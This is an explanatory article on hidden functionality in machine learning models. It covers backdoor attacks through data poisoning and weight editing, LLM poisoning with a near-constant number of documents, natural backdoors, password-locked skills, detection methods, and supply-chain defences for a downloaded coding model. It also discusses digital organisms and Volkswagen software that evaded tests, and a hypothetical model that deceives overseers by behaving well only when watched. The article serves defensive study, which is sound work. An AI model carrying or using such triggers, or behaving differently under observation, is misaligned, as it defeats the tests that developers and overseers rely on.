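# Unplanned capabilities and planted trojans as one category of hidden functionality in machine learning models

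## What the hidden-functionality category contains

Hidden functionality is anything a trained machine learning model can do, or that someone can make it do, without its developers or users knowing. The term covers two different things, backdoors and unplanned capabilities. A backdoor, or trojan, is a rule that someone plants in a model so that it misbehaves when a chosen signal appears and behaves normally otherwise. An unplanned capability is a skill that comes out of ordinary training although nobody aimed for it, and developers may learn of it late or not at all. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning researchers, puts both under the heading "Hidden Model Functionality".

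If planted trojans and unplanned capabilities are the same kind of problem, a tool that finds trojans should also help find unknown capabilities, and a laboratory can practice the search on models in which it has planted trojans itself. Otherwise, success at finding trojans is poor evidence that a tool can find anything else.

Both are possible because of the way people build neural networks. A conventional program is a list of instructions that programmers wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function $F_\Theta$ whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers $\Theta$, the weights, and nobody writes those by hand. The developer supplies examples $x_i$ with correct answers $z_i$, and an optimisation procedure looks for the weights that make the total error as small as it can:

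$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. The formula constrains what the model does on the examples but not on any other input. People cannot work out the rest of its behaviour by reading the finished weights as they would read code. Hendrycks and colleagues call the weights "inscrutable" and add that developers test models on specific cases, which reveals little about how complete a model's good behaviour is.

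*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compares buying a trained network with buying a computer chip. A chip buyer who suspects tampering can check the chip against a trusted reference copy, but the buyer of a trained network has no such copy. Because networks sometimes make mistakes anyway, one wrong answer does not prove tampering.

Nobody has a list of everything a model can do. When it came to skills, this hardly mattered for early systems. For example, a model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, sorts images into ten classes and can do little else. But the skills of a model that continues any text in any style are not limited in this way.

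### Backdoors and the two routes in

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a building that admits people by facial recognition. An attacker has tampered with the recognition model so that a particular piece of jewellery works as a trigger, the input pattern that switches on the hidden behaviour. The lock admits staff, keeps strangers out and passes every check the security team runs, but it also opens for the attacker when they wear the jewellery.

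The exact version of the idea is four years older. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a network and accepts the result only if its accuracy on the user's own test data reaches some level $a^*$. The attacker therefore has to satisfy two conditions. The tampered model must pass that accuracy test. And for every input $x$ that contains the trigger, written $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$, it must give an answer $l(x)$ that differs from the one an honestly trained model would give:

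$$\forall x: \mathcal{P}(x)=1, \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

A trojaned model can do well on the user's test data and still misbehave when a trigger appears, because the test data contain no triggers. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of American street signs that a yellow sticky note could fool, yet it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and the trigger reduced accuracy by 25 percent on average.

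Physical objects can work as triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing seven everyday items, including sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings, and added the pictures to the training data of three face-recognition networks. With a quarter of the data poisoned, sunglasses fooled the networks 94 to 100 percent of the time, and most of the other items did about as well. Earrings worked only 58 to 85 percent of the time, and in the network where they worked best, accuracy on ordinary faces dropped to 63 percent, which any user would notice. Face-recognition models rely on the centre of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. The door-lock story is therefore sound, though sunglasses would work better for the attacker than this kind of jewellery.

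An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data or by editing its weights. To poison the data, the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns the association during training. For the door lock, these would be photographs of people wearing the chosen item, all labelled as one authorised employee. Hendrycks and colleagues expected poisoning to get easier as developers trained on more material scraped from the internet, where anyone can upload a doctored image or a snippet of code.

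In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a trojan. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that each contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The team chose gibberish, a crude payload, because it is easy to measure during training. The near-constant number matters because many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and therefore more documents as datasets grew.

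An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the model's weights directly. Gu and colleagues had already allowed for a dishonest trainer who sets the weights by hand, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoors worked more than 96 percent of the time across four datasets and four network designs, and the extra freedom of direct editing let them evade many existing defences. A developer who inspects every training example would still miss such a backdoor if someone altered the model afterwards.

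### Emergent and latent capabilities

An emergent capability is a skill that appears with more scale or more training, although it was not a training target. The standard example is arithmetic, which larger versions of the language model GPT-3 learned without being explicitly taught it. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues define emergence more generally, as a hazard that arises when a system grows or its parts combine, and that is absent from smaller versions.

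A latent capability is a skill a model has but does not show under ordinary prompts. One example is an image system whose users found, after its release, that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures noticeably better. Bringing out such skills through better prompts, further training or access to tools is called elicitation. A good performance proves that the model has the skill, but a poor one may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

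A skill can be emergent without being latent, because "emergent" describes how the skill arose and "latent" describes whether it shows. For example, a large model may acquire a skill that smaller models lack and display it in its first conversation. If the skill instead appears only when a user happens on the right wording, it is also latent until then.

### Unintended and unknown

Whether anyone intended a behaviour is a separate question from whether anyone knows about it. GPT-3's developers, for example, did not train it to do arithmetic but found that it could when they tested it. A backdoor is the reverse, since the attacker intended it and the model's owner does not know about it. The same behaviour can also be known to some people and unknown to others, as in a laboratory exercise where one team plants a behaviour and a second team searches for it.

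Whether a functionality is hidden therefore depends on who knows about it, and that can change. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their appendix that something novel is an "unknown unknown" when it emerges and can become a "known unknown" once someone detects it. A skill can thus leave the category even though its origin and the model's weights stay the same.

The paper is inconsistent about what makes functionality hidden. Its overview of the agenda refers to "unexpected" functionality, its passage on capabilities refers to skills that designers "do not initially realize", and a few paragraphs later it refers to "unintended functionality". These are three different properties. A developer who trains a larger model may fully expect it to pick up skills nobody trained for, without knowing which. The remedies also differ, since developers need to search for skills they don't know about, but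 once they know about an unwanted skill, they need to decide whether to remove it or guard it.

### Section 3.3 of the 2021 paper

The agenda divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps models withstand hazards, monitoring identifies hazards, alignment steers models, and systemic safety addresses the world around the model, such as the security of the computers it runs on. Hidden functionality falls under monitoring, along with anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs or misuse) and "representative model outputs" (getting models to report their confidence and knowledge honestly). The illustration that opens the monitoring section reduces hidden functionality to two tasks, finding trojans and scanning for capabilities.

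In the paper's last version, of June 2022, section 3.3 has two subsections, "Backdoors" and "Emergent Hazardous Capabilities". The second recommends that researchers concentrate on capabilities that could create hazards or directly reduce them, rather than list every surprising thing a model can do.

This widened an existing term, which in security research had meant planted functionality. Liu and colleagues defined a neural trojan in 2017 as malicious hidden functionality that a vendor builds into a network, and too used the example of a face-recognition system that lets a spy into a building. Some security researchers still use the term that way. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) describe a backdoor attack as embedding "a hidden functionality", then look for the green sunglasses or red hat that would set it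 off.

For backdoors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better detectors that keep up with new attacks, ways to spot poisoned training data, and ways to remove a backdoor from a model. They also suggest reconstructing a clean dataset from the model, and ask for methods that deal with backdoors an attacker inserted by hand, where there is no poisoned data to find.

The proposals on capabilities are more varied, as one would expect for a problem with no established field. Hendrycks and colleagues list emergent capabilities among the problems that are new since earlier agendas. One proposal is for large research groups to begin scanning models for many potential capabilities that no one has yet observed. They could use a growing testbed that checks whether a model can, for example, run malicious code supplied by a user, produce illegal content, or write convincing but false text on any subject.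 A more ambitious method is to predict what a model can do from its weights alone, which might reveal skills that standard prompts do not bring out. Researchers could also extrapolate future capabilities from present trends and treat odd failures as possible symptoms of unintended functionality.

Besides detecting dangerous capabilities, the paper calls for training methods that keep a model from acquiring them and methods that make a model forget them. It warns that it may be hard to tell whether a capability is gone or only harder to detect.

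The capabilities subsection also warns that some emergent capabilities may resist monitoring. The paper cites digital organisms in an evolution experiment that came to detect when the experimenter was testing them and "play dead", and Volkswagen cars that the company designed to get past emissions tests. An advanced model might similarly drift into deceiving its overseers because deception earns approval in training. It would behave well under observation and differently otherwise, much like a model with a backdoor, except that nobody planted the behavior. The paper, published in 2021, presents this as a conceivable future development and gives no example from a machine learning model of the time.

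### What ties the two halves together

The paper contains two explicit bridges between backdoors and capabilities, each only a sentence or two long.

One is a proposal for testing the tests. Suppose a laboratory scans a new model for hidden capabilities and finds none. Either the model has none, or the scan is blind, and the result looks the same in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers implant hidden functionality themselves and see whether the method picks it up. The quantity at stake is what statisticians call sensitivity:

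$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{hidden functions found}}{\text{hidden functions found} + \text{hidden functions missed}}$$

In an ordinary model, nobody can fill in the second term of the denominator, the number of missed functions, because nobody knows how many there are. Researchers who plant behaviours in a model can, because they know what there is to find. This is a real advantage with no obvious substitute, but the resulting figure holds only for functions like the planted ones. Applying it to a skill that developed during ordinary training means assuming that the detector finds both kinds equally well, and the 2021 paper contains no argument for that assumption.

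The paper also links trojans and unplanned capabilities by proposing an adaptive competition. Detectors that researchers tune against a fixed collection of known backdoors may do well on that collection and badly on the next attack. In the competition, researchers would play both attackers, who hide something in a model, and auditors, who try to find it. According to the paper, this could be a good way of "grounding general hidden model functionality detection research", where "general" extends the claim beyond backdoors. An adaptive opponent makes for a demanding test, but attackers deliberately conceal what they plant, while most unplanned capabilities are obscure only because no one has looked in the right place. Auditors who practise against attackers could well become good at recognising deliberate concealment without learning where to look for capabilities that no one planned.

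Hendrycks gave his reason for including backdoors in comments on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He wrote that work on hidden functionality helps avoid "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well while it is weak or being watched, then changes once it can get away with it. He called backdoors a "potentially useful related problem" because they concern "latent but potential sharp changes in behavior". A trojaned model is a small, available example of a system that behaves normally and then abruptly changes.

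That claim is modest and narrower than the heading. It connects backdoors to sudden changes in behaviour, such as the covert behaviour in the passage about digital organisms, but it has much less to do with arithmetic or better pictures, which are skills and involve no such change. The paper is less direct about the scenario because, as Hendrycks explained, he and his coauthors were writing for mainstream researchers and kept existential risk implicit. They also preferred specific, tractable problems to a broad call for "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside models, and they wanted problems that could attract more researchers. Backdoors already had benchmarks and attackers. Hendrycks does not say that this is why the section includes them, but it would fit the strategy he describes.

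The appendix marks each of the paper's twelve problems against five kinds of hazard. Only anomaly detection and hidden functionality are marked for both emergence and adversaries. Hidden functionality also gets the top grade for importance and a middling one for neglectedness and for tractability. The tractability grade covers both subsections, so a reader can't tell whether the paper rates trojans as more tractable than unplanned capabilities.

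### Four kinds of hidden functionality

Hidden functionality varies in whether somebody put it into the model on purpose, and in whether it is a fault (misbehaviour that a trigger sets off) or a competence (a skill the model could use). A backdoor is a planted fault, and a latent capability is an unplanned competence. Unplanned faults and planted competences also exist, but the 2021 headings do not cover them.

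The unplanned fault is the natural backdoor, a trigger that reliably causes errors in a model trained on clean data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, came to it through an analogy with software, where a few security holes are the work of malicious programmers and many more are honest mistakes. They reasoned that neural networks might have honest mistakes of the same shape. Under their informal definition, a normally trained model has a natural backdoor if one fixed change, applied to any input, makes the model put it in the wrong class while a human would still put it in the right one. For a small patch on an image the change is

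$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the pattern, $m$ a mask that determines where the pattern replaces the image, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The same formula describes a planted patch. What differs is the order of events: an attacker picks $m$ and $\delta$ before training, whereas someone who looks for a natural backdoor searches for them afterwards.

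Tao and colleagues found that a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture made a standard, downloadable image classifier assign about 94 percent of 50,000 test images to one wrong class. In a sentiment classifier for film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 percent of the test samples. Nobody had poisoned either model. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) has extended the search for such natural backdoors to models that process program code.

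Natural backdoors do not fit the 2021 definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues separate backdoors, which adversaries insert at training time, from adversarial examples, which attackers craft at test time to fool a model nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction when they described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". A natural backdoor is a bug in that sense, but it works like a planted backdoor, with one fixed trigger for many inputs. Natural backdoors also make detectors harder to validate, because measuring false alarms requires models known to be clean, and training on clean data does not guarantee a model without triggers.

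A planted competence is a skill that researchers have hidden in a model. One team takes a model that can solve, for example, a certain class of mathematics problem and trains it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A second team then tries to recover the skill without the password. The exercise follows the 2021 proposal to implant functionality, but with a skill instead of a fault.

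| | Triggered fault | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | **Backdoor.** A face-recognition lock opens for anyone wearing the attacker's chosen item. | **Skill hidden by researchers.** A model solves a kind of problem only when the prompt contains a password. |
| **Unplanned** | **Natural backdoor.** The word "tomatoes" flips a sentiment classifier's verdict on a film review. | **Latent capability.** An image model draws better pictures when the request contains an unusual phrase. |

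The columns are easier to separate for classifiers than for language models. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The trigger and the compliance were planted, so the case belongs with the backdoors. But much of the ability a model uses to comply with a harmful request was already there, so the backdoor also gives access to an existing capability. The covert behaviour that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined fits partly in both columns too. It is unplanned and takes considerable skill, but it has a trigger of sorts in the absence of an observer.

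The 2021 category includes both the backdoor, at the top left of the table, and the latent capability, at the bottom right, which differ in both origin and kind. If a trojan detector fails to find an unknown skill, we therefore cannot tell from the failure alone whether the detector needed traces left by an attacker or was built to find faults and could not recognise a skill. The natural backdoor and the skill hidden by researchers each differ from the backdoor in only one respect, so experiments on those two can distinguish the explanations.

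## How the threat models differ and where they meet

A threat model describes who might do harm, what they know, what they can access, and what the defender can check. With a backdoor, an attacker chose the trigger, knows what it is, and intends to use it. An unplanned capability has no such attacker, at least at first, and most of the practical differences between the two threat models follow from that.

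| | Planted backdoor | Unplanned capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose it** | The attacker | Nobody |
| **Who knows of it** | The attacker, from the start | Nobody at first, then whoever comes across it |
| **Who can exploit it** | Whoever has the trigger, often the attacker alone | Anyone who finds a prompt that works |
| **Who works to keep it hidden** | The attacker | Usually nobody |
| **How specific the trigger is** | Very: one pattern, phrase or object | Loose: many wordings may do |
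| **The developer's position** | Victim, unless the developer is the attacker | Source |
| **Remedy** | Reject the model or clean it | Restrict the skill, guard it or withhold the model |

The remedies differ because a model's owner has no use for a backdoor and would want it removed, while an unplanned capability often has legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues took a digit classifier whose trojan responded to more than 99 percent of its triggers and trained it further. Afterwards, fewer than 6 percent of the triggers still worked, and accuracy on ordinary digits had fallen from 98 to 96 percent, a loss most owners would accept. But a model that can find security holes in a program is as useful to the people who maintain the program as to attackers, so developers have a reason to keep the skill and control who may use it.

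Publishing a backdoor's trigger lets owners of the model filter it out, but also lets anyone with access to an unprotected copy use it. By contrast, blocking a published prompt that brings out a dangerous skill does little, because other wordings will probably work.

How much help a defender can expect depends on the developer's position. A developer whose training data was poisoned by an attacker wants the backdoor found and can hand over training records. A dishonest vendor, the attacker Liu and colleagues considered, wants the backdoor to stay hidden and won't provide those records. A developer whose model has an unplanned capability built it in good faith but may also be selling it, which could make them less willing to help.

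Unplanned capabilities and planted trojans are the two clearest cases of hidden functionality, and the natural backdoor falls between them. Its trigger is as narrow as a planted trojan's, but nobody chose it, and anyone who finds it can exploit it.

### An opponent who chooses where to hide

Searching for something that a person has hidden is harder than searching for something that ended up in an odd place by chance. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose testers divide all the inputs a model might receive into regions, such as kinds of prompt, and search region $i$ with probability $s_i$. Assume, generously, that they find whatever is in a region they search. If an accident lies in region $i$ with probability $p_i$, their chance of finding it is

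$$P(\text{find the accident}) = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

An attacker who knows the search plan will put the trigger where coverage is thinnest, so the chance becomes

$$P(\text{find the backdoor}) = \min_i s_i$$

Suppose there are 100 regions and the testers can search only 20. If 90 percent of accidents fall in 20 of the regions and the testers search those, they have a 90 percent chance of finding an accident but will never find a backdoor that an informed attacker has placed elsewhere. If they choose 20 regions at random, they have a 20 percent chance of finding either kind. The best plan against accidents is therefore the worst against an informed attacker, and no single way of choosing the 20 regions is best for both.

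Liu and colleagues described the simplest version of this in 2017. Their attacker chooses a trigger outside the range of inputs the buyer considers legitimate, because the buyer would find a trigger inside that range during testing.

Real attackers have less freedom than the formula allows. They may not know how the defender searches, and they need a trigger that they can deliver and the model can learn. In the face-recognition experiments, for example, earrings made a poor trigger. The true figure for a backdoor lies between the minimum and the sum. To estimate the minimum, testers need opponents who adapt, as in the contest that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

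The accidents that remain after testing are also in unlikely places, because testers have already searched the likely ones and fixed what they found. Software engineers knew about this effect long before anyone worried about neural networks.

### Sorting flaws by origin in software security

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) classified 50 documented flaws, most of them in operating systems, by how each got in, when it got in, and where in the system it was. They called how a flaw got in its "genesis", and counted 10 flaws as intentional and malicious, 8 as intentional but not malicious, and 32 as inadvertent. The collection was not a representative sample, and they warned against treating these proportions as typical.

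Sorting flaws by whether they were introduced accidentally or deliberately helps an organisation decide how to spend money on security. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce their number. If the serious ones are sabotage, those measures will help much less, and the organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers, pay for penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and buy virus detection.

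One of their illustrations is very close to a backdoor in a neural network. A programmer of cash machines has to write a check that the number a customer types matches the number on the card. By adding one condition, the programmer can make the machine accept the typed number 9999 as well:

$$\text{permit if}\quad \text{PIN}_{\text{card}} = \text{PIN}_{\text{keyed}} \;\;\text{or}\;\; \text{PIN}_{\text{keyed}} = 9999$$

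Customers would never notice a hidden function in a program, but a reviewer who read the code would see it at once, so a malicious programmer would have to disguise it better. Landwehr and colleagues considered object code, the machine-readable form of a program, a good hiding place for malicious flaws because it is so hard to understand. A model's weights are an even better hiding place because they have no source code for a reviewer to read.

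Landwehr and colleagues acknowledged that intent is hard to establish. A feature that lets engineers repair a system remotely may also let an intruder in, and a saboteur can disguise a planted flaw as a mistake. They still thought people could tell planted flaws from accidental ones in practice, since "inadvertently created Trojan horse programs are hardly likely!" That reasoning holds for programs, where somebody has to write each condition, but not for neural networks, which can develop natural backdoors that nobody planted.

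Accidental flaws and sabotage are both hard to find, because saboteurs hide their work on purpose and the accidental flaws that survive testing tend to sit in code that rarely runs. Landwehr and colleagues added that an accidental flaw can be just as dangerous as a deliberate one once an intruder exploits it.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports that the researcher Howard later objected to listing viruses and Trojan horses as flaws, because the flaw is whatever defect let them in. If his argument applies to models, developers should focus less on the backdoor itself than on closing the route it came through, such as unguarded training data or a stolen password, which also protects the next model. They cannot do the same for an unplanned capability, because it comes from ordinary training, without which there would be no model.

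The genesis scheme was later used in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software and hardware weakness that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. The entry now titled *DEPRECATED: Motivation/Intent* (2006) was a category that came from Landwehr's taxonomy. MITRE withdrew it in November 2017 because it had made the list's structure needlessly deep and complex, and has also retired the matching categories for intentional and inadvertent weaknesses. MITRE's reason for the withdrawal concerned how the list was organised, so the decision is weak evidence that origin does not matter to a defender.

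MITRE's 2012 entry *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", defines the term without mentioning intent. It covers any function that is missing from the documentation and the specification, and that users and administrators cannot reach in an obvious way. Examples include malicious code, a hidden game, and an account with a fixed password that a developer left in to make maintenance easier. The stated reason for grouping them is that even a harmless hidden function gives attackers more to exploit.

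CWE-912 appears to be a precedent for the 2021 heading, though a narrower one than the shared name suggests. It groups sabotage with jokes and shortcuts, and somebody wrote every example on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues broadened the category to include skills that nobody wrote.

The entry's advice also transfers badly to neural networks. To detect hidden functions, MITRE recommends running the program under test, noting which code never ran, and inspecting that code closely. This works well against an opponent who hides functions in code that rarely runs. But in most neural networks, nearly all the weights take part in every calculation, so there is no unused portion to inspect.

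### When an accident resists monitoring

The best argument for a single threat model is that if ordinary training can produce a property that escapes detection, the defender faces something like an opponent, even though no person is involved. This challenges the table's entry that nobody works to keep an unplanned capability hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues offered two precedents for such a property, digital organisms and Volkswagen's cars.

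*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes an account by a researcher named Ofria, whose organisms were small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. They could copy faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

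Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria eventually realised that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs had passed the test, and they copied faster than ever outside it.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

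The case supports the claim about accidents, since nobody designed the evasion and Ofria was trying to prevent what it concealed. But the evasion depended on Ofria using the test to decide which organisms survived, which over many generations selected for whatever passed. A laboratory that scans a finished model once doesn't create this pressure. If it retrains or discards every model that fails, then scans again with the same test, it repeats Ofria's mistake by gradually selecting for models that pass.

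The second kind of evasion also differs from a backdoor because the organisms did not recognize the test. An organism that performs a task half the time would go undetected through ten independent tests only about once in a thousand, but repeating tests does not help detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, built the hidden function deliberately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for stricter American limits and found that they could not meet those limits with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the published driving patterns of the official test. The car kept its emissions within the limits during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The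 department reported separately that an engineer named Liang had admitted that he and others designed the software to cheat the tests.

People planted this device, so it can't show whether concealment can arise by accident. It does support the claim about incentives, which is all that Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly drew from it: when passing a test is rewarded, someone may find it easier to satisfy the test than the purpose behind it. The case also illustrates an adaptive opponent well. In 2014 the engineers added a check on the steering wheel's angle so that the software could recognise a test more reliably, and the company presented the update to regulators as an improvement. When regulators asked about the high readings on the road, employees spent more than 18 months suggesting innocent mechanical faults. Landwehr and colleagues had allowed for malicious flaws disguised as inadvertent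 ones.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cars by testing them on the road, and published the discrepancy in 2014. Measurement in ordinary use had also solved Ofria's problem, so the same method worked on both a planted evasion and an unplanned one. This is one reason for treating them together.

Observing ordinary use would work less well for finding a backdoor than it did for the cars. The cars misbehaved everywhere except in the test, so a few drives were enough to show it. The owner of a backdoored model could watch it in ordinary use for years and see nothing wrong until an attacker uses the backdoor.

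Unlike selection, an attacker can also anticipate a test that nobody has run yet. Ofria's organisms adapted only to tests they had already been through. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that advanced models that were also capable planners might be skilled at hiding deception from their monitors. Such a model would also be able to anticipate new tests, so the defender would have to plan for the minimum in the earlier formula even with no attacker involved.

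### A company downloads a coding model

Suppose a payments company downloads an open-weight coding model, whose weights anyone may copy and run. The model will write code, run tests and open files on the company's computers. The company did not train the model and has never seen the training data. Many organisations are in this position, and the TrojAI programme of IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, focused on defences for them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's findings.

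A company worried about a planted backdoor might picture a model that writes sound code until the company's name appears in a file, then adds a line that sends customers' card numbers to an outside address. (CWE-912 gives a similar line as its example of malicious code.) Testing the model on ordinary programming tasks will not reveal this.

The company can first check that the downloaded file is identical to the one the publisher released, which is the only mitigation CWE-912 lists. This check rules out tampering in transit but not tampering by the publisher. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, a public list of vulnerabilities filed under CWE-912, includes the software package sweetalert2, whose own maintainer added audio or video messages unrelated to the package's purpose, so users who verified their download would still have received them.

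Next, the company can ask where the model came from. An honest publisher may have trained on poisoned code or started from another group's compromised model, and Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that one compromised model could spread its backdoor to many others. The company can favour publishers that document their data and their starting model, but Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such outside material fully.

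It can also search the model itself. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 125 trillion three-fragment phrases, and at a million tests a second they would take roughly four years. TrojAI's teams mainly used two other methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and did best on small models for which the team had reference models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to an input pattern that would set off a backdoor, and was arguably the programme's most successful method. Neither gives the company much assurance, because Reese and colleagues judge that the range of possible text inputs and subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept, defeat traditional detection in large language models. Nor could the company be certain of having removed a backdoor it did find. If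 it has good reason for suspicion, it should use another publisher's model. (Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable make the case for caution stronger still.)

When the concern is an unplanned capability, the company has to start with what the model could do with the access it is about to get. For example, the model might be able to find and use passwords in a configuration file, run malicious code supplied by a customer, or break into a neighbouring system. Testers should give the model the same tools it will have in use and try hard to bring out its best performance. If the company trains the model further on its own code, that training can add new capabilities, so the company has to test again.

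Switching publishers is a poor remedy here, because another model of similar strength may well have learned the same skill. The model can no longer be withheld, since its weights are public. The company can still limit what the model can do by running it on a machine without internet access, giving it only the passwords it needs, and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

These limits also reduce the damage a backdoor can do, so the company can apply them without knowing which threat it faces. But isolation protects the company only from what the model does while it runs. The line that sends away card numbers does its harm later, when the finished program is in use. To catch it, someone has to read the code the model wrote before release, treating it as the work of a programmer who may be trying to deceive them. This takes longer than looking for honest mistakes. A payments company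 is an attractive target and may find the extra hours worth paying for, while a company that makes a crossword app may reasonably spend them on testing.

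## What theory says about telling planted from unplanned

Someone who discovers strange behaviour in a model may want to know whether it was planted. They could examine the training data, the trained weights, or the model's behaviour on a particular input. Theorists have studied all three approaches, and in each case the investigator must assume something about the data, the attacker or the model to get an answer.

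### Planted patterns and natural features in training data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, considered a defender who has the whole training set and suspects that an attacker altered a small share of it. Many defences treat the altered examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Statisticians can prove that such methods work when something is known about the unaltered data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data.

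Suppose a dataset has 1,000 animal photographs, 100 of them of cats, and ten of the cats wear hats. No other animal does. Perhaps some owners like to dress up their cats. Or perhaps an attacker added the ten pictures so that any animal in a hat would pass for a cat. The files are the same either way, and so is the model that learns from them. A detector that sees only the dataset $S$ must therefore report "planted" with the same probability $q$ in both cases:

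$$P(\text{false alarm} \mid \text{owners}) + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{attacker}) = q + (1-q) = 1$$

If an attacker plants photos of cats in hats in the training data, a detector that always flags them will also always flag the same kind of photos when cat owners took them innocently. To do better, the defender needs outside knowledge, such as how often people photograph cats in hats.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards "cat". They also found a trigger in the untouched dataset, since adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model answer "tennis ball". This example is less convincing, because a picture with a tennis ball in it arguably deserves that label. The hat example is still enough for the argument, which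 rests on logic and examples more than on a formal theorem.

Every defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, but attackers have trained models in which they do not. Others assume that the trigger is small, an assumption violated by a larger trigger such as a hat.

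Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of a model on examples with that feature, when exactly $k$ of its training examples had it. (A higher output means more confidence in the label the example carries.) The feature's strength is the difference that one more example makes:

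$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more training picture of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot about that breed, but one more picture with grass in it teaches it very little about grass. An attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect, so the trigger should be a strong feature, meaning one the model learns a lot about from each example. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

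To build a detector on this assumption, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and estimated how much including each training image changed the models' output on every other image. The detector looks for a group of images that strongly support one another, removes the highest-scoring tenth of the dataset, and trains a new model on the rest. They proved that if the backdoor is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, and the estimates are accurate enough, the best-scoring group of the right size is exactly the poisoned set. An exact search would take too long, so the working version approximates it.

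They tested the detector on eight attacks. The models classified 11 to 76 percent of triggered images correctly before cleaning and 83 to 85 percent afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks but worse on the other two, where the attacker had kept the labels correct.

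In one of the eight settings, the strength assumption failed at first. The measured strength was close to zero because the attacker had poisoned 5 percent of the images, and random halves of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets containing 30 percent of the dataset. But they recognised the failure by comparing their estimates with the list of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

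The detector finds strong features whether or not anyone planted them. It would still remove a tenth of the images from a clean dataset, probably including those that contain some strong natural feature. It is therefore a reasonable tool for finding both planted and natural backdoors, provided a person then decides what to do about each. It is less suited to finding a skill such as arithmetic, which a model may learn from scattered training examples that share no pattern. It also needs the training data, which the payments company that downloaded a coding model did not have.

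### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

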